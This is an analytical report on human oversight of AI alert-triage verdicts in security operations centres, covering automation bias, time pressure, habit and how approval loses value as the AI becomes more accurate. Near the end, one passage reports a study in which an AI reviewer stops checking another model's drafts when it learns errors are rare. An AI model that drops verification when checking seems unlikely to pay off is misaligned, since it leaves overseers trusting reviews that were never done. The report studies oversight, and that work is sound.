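Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, several of which deliberately slow people down. The one most relevant to alert triage is having analysts record their own answer before they see the AI's. Analysts would also take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and do some work without AI to keep up their skills. Employers would stop rewarding people for how much work they clear.

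The Control group in the phishing trial judged the emails without seeing a verdict, so its results give a rough idea of what analysts might achieve by answering first. If analysts matched that group's accuracy and speed on the 882 emails that the agent calls benign in the earlier example, they would find 20 attacks instead of 13 and need about 35 hours instead of 26.5. They would also disagree with the AI about some 300 harmless emails, and someone would have to settle each disagreement. The extra work would achieve nothing if analysts simply deferred to the AI once they saw its answer.

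Busy teams will object that they do not have time for this. When analysts already leave many alerts uninvestigated, spending longer on one may mean that nobody opens another. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so people may resist the change.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be done either entirely by humans or entirely by automation, and showed little interest in anything in between. Their preferences do not show which arrangement catches more attacks, but analysts who dislike a shared process may put little effort into it.

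Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce, so they would add friction only to the decisions that need human review and set limits on what an AI may do without approval. Canale tested a rule of this kind by sending the riskiest alerts to analysts whatever the model's verdict. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts this way. The two camps could agree on such a rule, though they would probably disagree about which decisions need review.

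### Where the saved time goes

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether analysts make better use of the time they no longer spend on benign alerts. In the example of 1,000 emails, auto-closing frees 26.5 hours and gives up 13 attacks. It is the better choice if analysts use those hours to find more than 13 other attacks, or to stop more dangerous ones.

Bono's productivity figures do not settle this. They show that analysts find attacks quickly among the emails the agent calls malicious, but once analysts have gone through those emails, they cannot find more attacks there by spending extra time. All the analysts in the trial judged the full queue, so none had spare time to use elsewhere.

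Spending the hours on alerts that nobody now opens might achieve very little. In the SOC where one alert in 10,000 was a real attack, an analyst who spent 26.5 hours checking randomly chosen alerts, at a minute each, would have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing at least one attack. The same hours could be much more useful if the analyst spent them responding faster to a confirmed intrusion or searching for an attacker the tools had missed.

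The Sophos deployment offers a little evidence that the saved time can be put to good use. Turcotte and colleagues report that AACT noticeably reduced the time to notify, but they give no figure and had no comparison group. They also say that companies like Sophos need to use analysts efficiently to take on more customers. Using the saved hours that way makes business sense, but existing customers then do not get the extra attention that is supposed to justify auto-closing.

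Mitchell and colleagues' argument is also a reason to doubt that attention transfers so easily from one task to another. Analysts at the Florida university recognized harmless Cloudflare tunnels because they knew how students used the network. If analysts learn this sort of thing from routine alerts, those on a team that closes such alerts unseen may have more time for difficult cases but know less about the network.

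## Whether time pressure makes analysts accept wrong verdicts

An analyst who spends an entire eight-hour shift approving verdicts, without breaks, has 480 minutes to divide among the verdicts in the queue. The table compares the average time per verdict with the time taken by two kinds of check. Analysts in the phishing trial spent about two minutes on an email, and Google says a typical manual analysis of an alert takes 30 minutes.

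| Verdicts in the shift | Average time for each | Share that could get two minutes | Share that could get 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 min 36 s | All | 32% |
| 100 | 4 min 48 s | All | 16% |
| 250 | 1 min 55 s | 96% | 6% |
| 500 | 58 s | 48% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 29 s | 24% | 2% |

Checking an AI verdict should usually take less than 30 minutes because the AI has already collected some of the records. But an analyst who wants to know whether the AI searched in the right place may well need more than two minutes.

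An analyst with 500 verdicts in the queue can't give even half of them a short look. The analyst could still catch most of the mistakes by approving the 400 routine verdicts unread and spending the day on the 100 most doubtful, provided the mistakes look doubtful. Analysts given more time also might not spend the extra time on checking. Most of the relevant experiments involve pilots' tasks, luggage screening or medicine.

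### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias largely to limited attention. When software is usually right, people have little reason to recheck it, so they turn their attention to other work, especially when several tasks compete for it. On this account, an analyst can gradually start accepting verdicts without deciding to trust the AI, and practice alone does not fix the problem.

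Much of the account goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports an experiment in which 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the system's failures than the others.

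People caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the reliability varied. They monitored badly only when they also had to fly the plane. A SOC analyst has similar distractions, such as a second ticket, a chat message, or a call from a user who cannot log in.

These were omission errors, though, whereas approving a wrong verdict is a commission error. Having several tasks is also different from having little time, although the two often go together.

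Analysts can accept wrong verdicts even when they have no competing tasks. In the phishing trial, analysts only had to judge emails, yet they accepted 46% of the wrong benign verdicts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that also found automation bias in people with a single task. That research suggests that the difficulty of checking the software's output may be a separate cause of the bias.

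### Three ways to accept the same wrong verdict

Suppose an alert reports a large encrypted transfer leaving the network at 2 a.m. The AI calls it benign because the nightly backup runs at that time. The firewall log, which the analyst can open, shows that the data went to an address the backup service does not use. An analyst could wrongly approve the closure in any of these ways:

- The analyst never opens the firewall log.
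- The analyst opens it, notices the unfamiliar address, and decides that the backup company must have added a server.
- The analyst opens it and looks at the address without taking it in. Asked a minute later, the analyst would say that the data went to the usual server.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides good evidence that the last of these happens. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at random.

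An automated aid diagnosed the faults for 42 of the students. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. Each reading appeared only when a student clicked on it, so the computer recorded which readings each student had opened.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it, while one of the 14 who worked without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of those 18 students had skipped some of the evidence, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

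The second experiment, with 88 students, was designed to find out why. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it. Six of these had not opened all the evidence. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report it, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow had been much too low. Only one student knew the contrary evidence and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

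Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain the students' poor recall, because only four of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall every reading they had checked.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation found that participants skipped far more evidence. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report that 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and that 80% of those had checked it incompletely. On the faults before the wrong diagnosis, the participants who later followed it had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught it.

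The last column of the table estimates the largest reduction in wrong acceptances that extra time could produce. The estimate assumes that everyone who skipped evidence would have opened it with more time and would then have caught the mistake.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Skipped some evidence | Opened all the evidence | Best case with more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | 80% of those | 20% of those | 15% |
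| Manzey and colleagues, first | 18 of 42 (43%) | 7 | 11 | 26% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | 11 of 88 (13%) | 6 | 5 | 6% |

The real gain would be smaller, since some of the people who opened the remaining evidence would not take it in. Still, extra time helps most directly with skipped evidence. An analyst who leaves the firewall log closed because 40 more alerts are waiting may open it on a quieter day. Extra time would help an analyst who explains the address away only if they used it to ask the backup company which servers it uses.

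It is doubtful that more time would help an analyst who looks at the evidence without taking it in. In the first experiment, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than those who missed it, but both groups had read at the same speed while the aid was right. The students who caught the mistake probably slowed down because they had noticed that something did not fit. A tight deadline could still do harm by discouraging an analyst who has noticed something odd from stopping to work it out.

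People may also hurry when nobody has set a deadline. One version of the aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Students with this version took 20.9 seconds on average to settle on a correct diagnosis, while those who had to do the repair themselves took about 28. Students with automatic repair were also more likely to skip the most laborious part of a check, adjusting the system and watching its response. A one-click approval in a SOC may encourage the same shortcut. However, students with automatic repair did not follow the wrong diagnosis significantly more often than the others.

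Analysts might accept fewer wrong verdicts if they gained nothing by approving quickly. Manzey and colleagues describe an older experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated aid waited for a fixed interval and then acted unless the operator vetoed it. Operators gained nothing by confirming early, and they spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses than people with a less automated aid did. But the groups were also under different amounts of time pressure, and practice had strong effects, so the result is hard to interpret. A fixed wait would also add a lot of time in a SOC, where a one-minute delay on each of 500 verdicts adds up to more than a shift.

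### Experiments that shortened the time

There is reasonable evidence that people check less when they are short of time. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* describes two experiments in which people searched images for a target, some of them with a highly reliable aid. The researchers tracked mouse movements and found that people searched less when time was short, and also when they had the aid. The second finding suggests that people followed the aid without checking thoroughly.

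The shorter time did not reduce accuracy for people with the aid. But overall accuracy can easily hide a rise in wrong acceptances, because an aid that is nearly always right keeps the score high even when people stop checking.

The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on whether people see the software's advice before or after making their own inspection. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. The shorter time hurt performance with or without the aid when the advice came first, but only without the aid when the advice came after people's own inspection. Analysts approving AI verdicts normally work in the less favorable order, because the verdict is already on the screen when they open the alert.

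Researchers disagree about how time pressure affected reliance in those experiments. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as evidence that people relied less on the software when time was short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, emphasize that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, and take this as a sign that time pressure may increase over-reliance.

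A 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, summarized by Salatino and colleagues, is a closer match to the approval step. Participants had to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer wrong recommendations when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. This is the most direct evidence here that time pressure causes wrong acceptances. The summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so a SOC manager can't use it to estimate how many more wrong verdicts analysts would accept if the queue grew.

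Salatino and colleagues' own experiment did not show such an effect. They asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 15 seconds or 4 seconds for each decision, and with or without AI advice. They expected people to rely on the AI more when they had less time. They report no effect of time on how often participants attacked, but they do not separate good advice from bad, so the experiment provides little evidence about wrong acceptances. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time, and AI advice reduced that feeling further. If analysts react similarly, they may feel less responsible for verdicts they approve in a hurry.

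The study by Rosbach and colleagues is more informative because it used trained professionals and measured the harm from wrong advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

An earlier report of the results, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right without AI switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected an expert's mistake.

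The time limit did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate. In those cases, the experts' reliance on the AI's figure averaged 0.65 with the time limit and 0.58 without it, where 0 means ignoring the figure and 1 means adopting it completely.

A triage verdict is either benign or malicious, with no degrees of error, so the frequency of harmful switches is the more relevant result for a SOC. That result doesn't support the idea that time pressure causes wrong acceptances. But the study had only 38 switches in all, so it could have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation that treats every estimate as independent, the time limit would have had to about double the rate of harmful switches for the study to have a good chance of detecting an effect.

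The rate of 38 in 560 (about 7%) also can't be compared with the 46% from the phishing trial, because the 560 estimates include all the cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, while the 46% covers only wrong verdicts.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a related study of pathologists, may help explain how time pressure affects reliance on AI. Without a time limit, the pathologists were more inclined to follow the AI when its figure was close to the one they had reached alone. With a time limit, this link was weaker, and they were less confident and relied on the AI more. The researchers suggest that hurried experts may follow the AI whether or not it agrees with their own judgment, which would remove one of the few protections against a wrong verdict.

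These experiments may understate the effect of time pressure on alert triage. Luggage screeners and pathologists have the evidence on screen from the start, so a time limit only reduces how long they can look at it. A security analyst often has to open another system, write a search and wait for the result. With 58 seconds for each verdict, the analyst may not have time to do this. In that case, the analyst has to approve or reject the verdict without checking it, or fall behind.

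### Haste, fatigue and habit

An analyst near the end of a busy shift is short of time and tired, and has just approved a long run of verdicts that were nearly all correct. Haste, fatigue, or a habit of approving could each lead to a wrong acceptance, and each needs a different remedy. A shorter queue would help with haste and sleep should help with fatigue, but the habit might persist after either.

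The luggage, vehicle and pathology experiments varied the time allowed for each decision, so they are evidence about haste rather than fatigue. Evidence on fatigue comes mostly from tasks in which people watch for rare signals. People tend to detect fewer signals the longer they watch, and researchers have seen this decline in cyber intrusion detection, train driving and industrial control. The decline may be smaller when analysts approve verdicts, because every alert requires a decision, which makes the work less passive than watching a screen. But it could be larger over eight hours than in a short laboratory session.

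Everyone in the 1993 flight experiment worked for the same length of time, so tiredness alone would not explain why the people using a system with constant reliability did worse. They probably did worse because the system never changed in a way that interrupted their routine.

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment tested the effect of using the aid for longer. Half of the students worked with it for 30 minutes and saw five correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The other half worked for two hours and saw 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one. Six of the 44 students in the short session followed the wrong diagnosis, as did five of the 44 in the long session. This suggests that the extra time and correct diagnoses didn't make students much more likely to follow a wrong one, but the groups were small. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with an increase of up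 to 12 percentage points. Two hours in a laboratory is also weak evidence about the effect of months in a SOC.

An early mistake by the aid had a much clearer effect. Half of the students in each session saw the aid make one wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the early mistake. In the long session, students who had seen it said their trust gradually recovered, but they kept checking almost everything, so a habit of accepting advice does not seem inevitable, at least over two hours.

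Other evidence suggests that habit does matter. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zhang found that people were especially prone to over-rely on AI recommendations when decisions were difficult and after they had interacted with the AI repeatedly. The participants were members of the public doing simple tasks. Analysts can draw on professional knowledge, but they also interact with the AI far more often.

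*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports the study that most closely resembles work in a SOC. Participants worked individually through a sequence of simulated alerts, and an AI recommended a priority and severity for each. Some alerts were clearly harmless or clearly malicious, and others were borderline or deliberately misleading. The software logged every decision and how long it took, and the researchers occasionally asked participants to explain their reasoning.

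One group of participants decided faster and diverged less from the AI as the session went on. They accepted its recommendations with little further scrutiny and often called their later decisions "obvious" or "straightforward". Another group, who had seen misleading recommendations early, remained skeptical and kept checking by hand. They often overrode the AI even when it was performing well. Participants were more likely to accept a recommendation when the AI worded it assertively.

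This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, but the evidence is hard to judge because Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part, how long the session lasted, how fast the decisions were, how often people accepted wrong recommendations, or any statistical test. Some participants were not professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with their comparison between people who met early errors and people who did not. Perhaps some participants noticed the early errors and others missed them, in which case those who noticed may have been more careful from the start.

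Analysts can decide faster and agree with the AI more often without accepting more wrong verdicts. People get quicker at any new task, and analysts may agree more because they have learned when the AI is right. Malamas and Koutras did not vary the time available, so their study can't show whether haste played a part. If the pattern is real, it could reflect habit, fatigue, practice or some mixture.

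In pilot studies for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), many people said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. Time pressure might therefore have little effect on analysts who are skeptical of the AI and a large effect on those who already rely on it. An average for the whole team would hide that difference.

### What the phishing trial can show about speed

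No published experiment seems to have varied the time pressure on SOC analysts while they approved AI verdicts. The phishing trial rewarded every analyst for speed, so it has no unhurried group for comparison. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment that might have the same limitation, because its analysts would also work under time pressure.

In the trial, analysts who saw no verdicts had the same reason to rush but missed far fewer of the same attacks, so hurry alone didn't cause the wrong acceptances. But it could have made analysts more likely to use the AI's answer as a shortcut. If so, the gap between the groups would shrink when analysts had no reason to rush, though we can't tell from the trial by how much.

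The analysts also worked more slowly than many SOCs could allow. At two minutes per verdict, an analyst would review 240 in a shift. A team that expects 500 from each analyst would need to work about twice as fast. If haste causes wrong acceptances, that team should expect to accept more than 46% of wrong benign verdicts, other things being equal.

Comparing the trial's fastest analysts with its slowest would not show whether time pressure makes analysts accept wrong verdicts. A skilled analyst may be both quick and accurate, and anyone may slow down over an email that is hard to judge. The wrong benign verdicts also came late in the queue, so the trial cannot separate the effect of haste from that of tiredness or habit.

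A better test would randomly give some analysts one minute per verdict and others five, include the same wrong verdicts in both queues, and record which evidence the analysts opened. If each analyst saw one wrong benign verdict, it would need about 390 analysts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptances from 46% to 56%, while Bono recruited 167 in total. Putting several wrong verdicts in each queue would reduce the number of analysts needed, but analysts who noticed an early one might start checking more carefully, as Manzey's students did.

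## Why approval catches less as the model becomes more accurate

An analyst can catch only the mistakes that the AI makes. A better model makes fewer, so approval stops fewer attacks even if analysts check as carefully as before. Analysts may also check less carefully once they find that the model is nearly always right, though most of the evidence for this comes from outside security.

### Fewer mistakes in the queue

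Let q be the share of benign verdicts that are wrong, a the chance that an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, and b the chance that they overturn a correct one. For every 1,000 benign verdicts, analysts catch 1,000q(1 − a) attacks and reopen 1,000(1 − q)b harmless alerts.

In the randomized phishing trial, analysts accepted 46% of the wrong benign verdicts and 86% of the right ones, so a is 0.46 and b is 0.14. One benign verdict in 20 was wrong, so q is 5%. The table keeps a and b fixed and lowers q. Its figures are calculated from the trial's group averages, and only the first row matches conditions that Bono tested.

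| q | Attacks among 1,000 benign verdicts | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts reopened | Reopened per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 27 | 133 | 5 |
| 2% | 20 | 10.8 | 137 | 13 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.7 | 139 | 52 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.27 | 140 | 518 |

Each figure in the last column is also a break-even point. With q at 5%, approval is worthwhile if a missed attack does more harm than about five needless reopenings. With q at 0.5%, the attack has to do more harm than about 52. At 0.5% there are only a tenth as many attacks to find, but about as many needless reopenings, because nearly all the verdicts are right in both cases.

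Counting analysts' time raises the break-even further. Reviewing 1,000 verdicts takes 30 hours at the trial's pace for harmless emails, about 1.8 minutes each. If a needless reopening takes half an hour, Google's figure for a typical manual analysis, those 30 hours equal the time spent on another 60 reopenings. The break-even then rises to about 7 with q at 5% and about 74 with q at 0.5%.

The trial was too small to estimate a precisely. By a standard calculation, the true value could be anywhere from about 34% to 59%. When q is 0.5%, that would put the break-even between 42 and 68, before counting analysts' time. This range is wide, but it matters much less than the tenfold change that comes from q.

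q can also be low because attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, a useless AI that called every alert benign would have a q of 0.01%, and analysts approving its verdicts would needlessly reopen about 2,600 alerts for each attack they caught. Before dropping approval because the AI's benign verdicts are nearly always right, a team should find out what share of attacks the AI catches.

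It is fairer to compare two systems on the same alerts. On ALERT-BENCH, q was 8.2% for the best of the five common designs and 0.7% for AIDA. With the phishing analysts' values for a and b, the break-even would be about 3 for the common design and 37 for AIDA. Analysts checking log evidence would probably have different rates, so these two numbers only illustrate how much a change of design can change the break-even.

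### Attention when failures are rare

So far a has stayed fixed, but *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) gives reasons to think it would rise as the model becomes more accurate. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while they watched several displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring.

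Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience and was worse on displays that took more mental effort to read. In the dissertation on this research, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) adds that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were poorer monitors overall.

The decline could be smaller in a SOC, where analysts must decide on every verdict. But judging whether an AI searched the right logs is mentally demanding, and the decline was largest for that kind of monitoring.

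Fetal heart rate monitoring is a closer parallel because people respond to explicit alerts. *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* describes an experiment with simulated heart tracings and a system that had low reliability, high reliability, or only one error. No participant in the single-error condition rejected the wrong alert. Trust ratings did not differ between the conditions. The wrong advice was an alert, though, so it resembles a wrong malicious verdict more than a wrong benign one.

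High accuracy may be only part of the explanation. In the 1993 flight experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants whose system had constant reliability, whether high or low, did worse than the others. Analysts might therefore relax with any model that performs steadily, even a mediocre one.

The best evidence from a security task concerns rare attacks rather than AI verdicts. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave participants 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because automation that removes most attacks leaves people more likely to miss the rest. The 1% result rests on about three attacks per participant, and the participants were doing office work rather than triage.

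*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI output in general. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying output can become harder as the output becomes more accurate. This argument is based on earlier research, not a new measurement.

The mistakes that remain as a model improves may also be harder to spot, which would raise the share of wrong verdicts that analysts accept even if they stayed fully alert. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a model's wrong benign verdicts are obvious and half are subtle, and that analysts accept 20% of the obvious ones and 72% of the subtle ones, or 46% overall. If a new model eliminates the obvious mistakes and most of the subtle ones, analysts will accept 72% of the rest without any change in their behavior. Someone who looked only at the acceptance rate might wrongly conclude that analysts had become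 complacent.

### What one visible failure does

Noticing an aid's mistake can make people check more. In the second space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail early on were much less likely to accept its later wrong diagnosis, although they checked only slightly more than the other students. In the two-hour session, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others.

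Seeing an earlier failure protected students mostly in the short session. After 30 minutes, six of the 22 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, and none of the 22 who had seen one did. After two hours, three of 22 who had seen no earlier failure accepted it, as did two of 22 who had seen one. This effect might therefore fade with time, but the groups are too small to show that it does.

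Experiencing an aid's failures also seems to help people catch only failures of the same kind. Bahner and colleagues trained some participants with an aid that twice failed to raise an alarm and told others only that it could fail. When the aid first missed a fault during the test, 80% of those who had only been told about failures overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, about three-quarters of both groups followed it.

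Earlier work by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system any more closely when the aid raised no alarm. If analysts learn in the same way, those who mostly see the AI's false alarms might become careful about malicious verdicts but keep trusting benign ones. This is only a plausible extension, because the experiments compared alarms with diagnoses rather than two kinds of verdict. If it holds, it would be a problem for a SOC, because wrong closures usually don't produce complaints the way wrong lockouts do.

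Analysts get few such lessons when the model is accurate. With a at 0.46 and 240 benign verdicts in a shift, an analyst would catch six or seven wrong ones per shift if q were 5%, about two every three shifts at 0.5%, and one every 15 shifts at 0.05%. These are again calculations from the phishing trial's average. An analyst who has stopped checking catches none, and so never sees a reason to start again.

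### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The experiments above mostly used artificial systems and students. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested professional recruiters and varied the accuracy of the AI they worked with to see whether a better AI could lead to worse decisions.

In the theory behind the experiment, a person can either follow the AI's advice or put in the effort to find the right answer for certain. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1, so checking is worth 0.9. If the advice has an 85% chance of being right, following it is worth only 0.85 on average, so the person checks and is always right. If the advice has a 95% chance of being right, following it is worth 0.95, so the person doesn't check and is right only 95% of the time, less often than with the worse advice. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that checking is imperfect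 in practice, but argues that the tension between better advice and human effort would remain.

In the experiment, 181 freelance recruiters each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applicants had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Each recruiter had either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and the instructions stated its accuracy. Recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, with feedback after each. The main results cover the remaining 32, which they judged without feedback. Each recruiter received an hourly wage and up to $20 extra for accuracy.

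The table gives averages calculated from the published regression results, which leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the weaker AI. They did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so it is less clear that they looked at more evidence. The one-point difference in accuracy between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored 7.37 and the group with the better AI scored 7.16, a borderline significant difference.

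The study is much stronger evidence that better AI makes people spend less time than that it makes them perform worse, though people often cite it as proof of worse performance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate and points out that the two sets of instructions differed in more than the percentage. The instructions described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the numbers did.

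Collins also observes that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have done ten points better if they had always followed it. They were less passive than the paper's title suggests, but their interventions did more harm than good.

The averages give rough estimates of a and b for the recruiters. With the 85% AI, they accepted about 48% of its wrong recommendations and overruled about 22% of its right ones. With the 75% AI, the estimates are about 5% and 31%. The 5% is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone misjudged more than a quarter of all applicants, so adjusted averages may be too crude for this calculation. But the direction fits Dell'Acqua's theory, and it would explain why overall accuracy hardly differed, since recruiters with the weaker AI caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice.

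People often overrule an AI that is almost never wrong. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters with the perfect AI that it had been correct more than 99% of the time, and they still rejected about 15% of its advice. Walton College's *Phishing for Billions When Accuracy Isn't Enough* describes similar behavior among ordinary computer users, who rely too little on anti-phishing tools even when researchers set the tools' accuracy to 100%.

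If b fell in proportion to q, from 14% to 1.4%, the break-even would stay at about five needless reopenings, however accurate the model became. The two findings suggest that b may not fall that far, though neither comes from security analysts.

### Bias or a sensible economy

Accepting more advice from a better adviser can be sensible. The phishing trial gave four points for correctly classifying an attack and one for a harmless email. If 5% of 1,000 benign verdicts were wrong, an analyst who accepted them all unread would score 950. An analyst with the same error rates as those who saw the verdicts would score about 925, and one with the Control group's error rates would score about 784, because that group called so many harmless emails malicious.

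Bono does not report these totals, which are calculated from group averages. They show that, under the trial's scoring, the analysts lost points by disagreeing with benign verdicts. Accepting everything would also have been faster, and speed counted toward their pay.

An ideal analyst would beat both totals by overturning a verdict only when the evidence was strong. A standard signal detection model can estimate how strong the evidence needs to be. It assumes that each email arouses some level of suspicion, that attacks arouse more on average than legitimate emails, and that the two ranges of suspicion overlap. The amount of overlap in the table comes from the Control group's results, and the analyst sets the threshold of suspicion that keeps total costs lowest.

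| q | Cost of a missed attack, in needless reopenings | Wrong verdicts an ideal analyst accepts | Right verdicts an ideal analyst overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 69% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 99% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 12% | 44% |

In the first row, which matches the trial, the ideal analyst would earn about 980 points. Compared with that analyst, the real analysts, who accepted 46% of the wrong verdicts, were too suspicious. In the second row, the ideal value of *a* rises to 99% as the model improves, so a rising acceptance rate alone doesn't show that analysts have become biased.

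*Counting the Bandages* (2026) is a useful comparison because it tested a reviewer that could not get bored. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked another AI model's drafts against company financial statements, using a tool that showed one line at a time. It caught 32% of the faulty drafts when allowed one lookup, 48% when allowed three, and all of them when allowed nine, which was enough to see every line.

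In a separate test, the reviewer learned the true error rate before each of 120 reviews. In 96% of them, it made either no lookups or all nine, switching from none to all at an error rate between 2% and 5%. This test of one AI model is not direct evidence about people, but it shows that a reviewer can stop checking because errors are rare, even without fatigue or a run of easy approvals.

An employer could pay reviewers to check verdicts, but the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found this in work summarized in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose that checking a verdict takes a dollar's worth of effort and always reveals any mistake. A bonus of $20 per mistake found would cover the effort if 5% of verdicts were wrong, but the bonus would have to be $200 if only 0.5%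 were wrong. Bastani and Cachon conclude that some managers may rationally choose a less reliable AI, or rely on the AI alone and accept the occasional failure.

But saving effort does not explain every wrong acceptance. Some of the students in Manzey's study accepted a wrong diagnosis after looking at the contrary evidence without taking it in. They had already made the effort to check, so accepting the diagnosis saved them no work.

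People may also follow an AI on cases it usually gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and participants who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Following the AI on these questions was a poor strategy, unless participants could not distinguish them from questions the AI handled well.

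The AI may have done little harm even here. Showing participants its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and made no significant difference on the ones it got wrong, so many of the participants who adopted a wrong answer might have reached one anyway.

The trial's points leave out the real cost of a missed attack. A four-to-one ratio may be reasonable for a crude phishing email that an employee has already reported, but it is far too low for a stolen administrator account that leads to ransomware. In the last row of the table, where a miss costs 400 times as much as a needless reopening, an analyst who accepted 46% of the wrong verdicts would be much too trusting. The employer also bears most of that cost, so an analyst can respond sensibly to the points or the pay and still accept far more verdicts than the employer would want.

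The calculations also leave out how attackers adapt. They treat q as a fixed property of the model, but an attacker who finds a kind of email or login that the model classifies as benign will use it repeatedly. Dell'Acqua mentions a similar problem in hiring, where applicants use websites to test their résumés against screening software. Sawyer and Hancock consider an attacker who deliberately makes attacks rare so that the defender stops noticing them.

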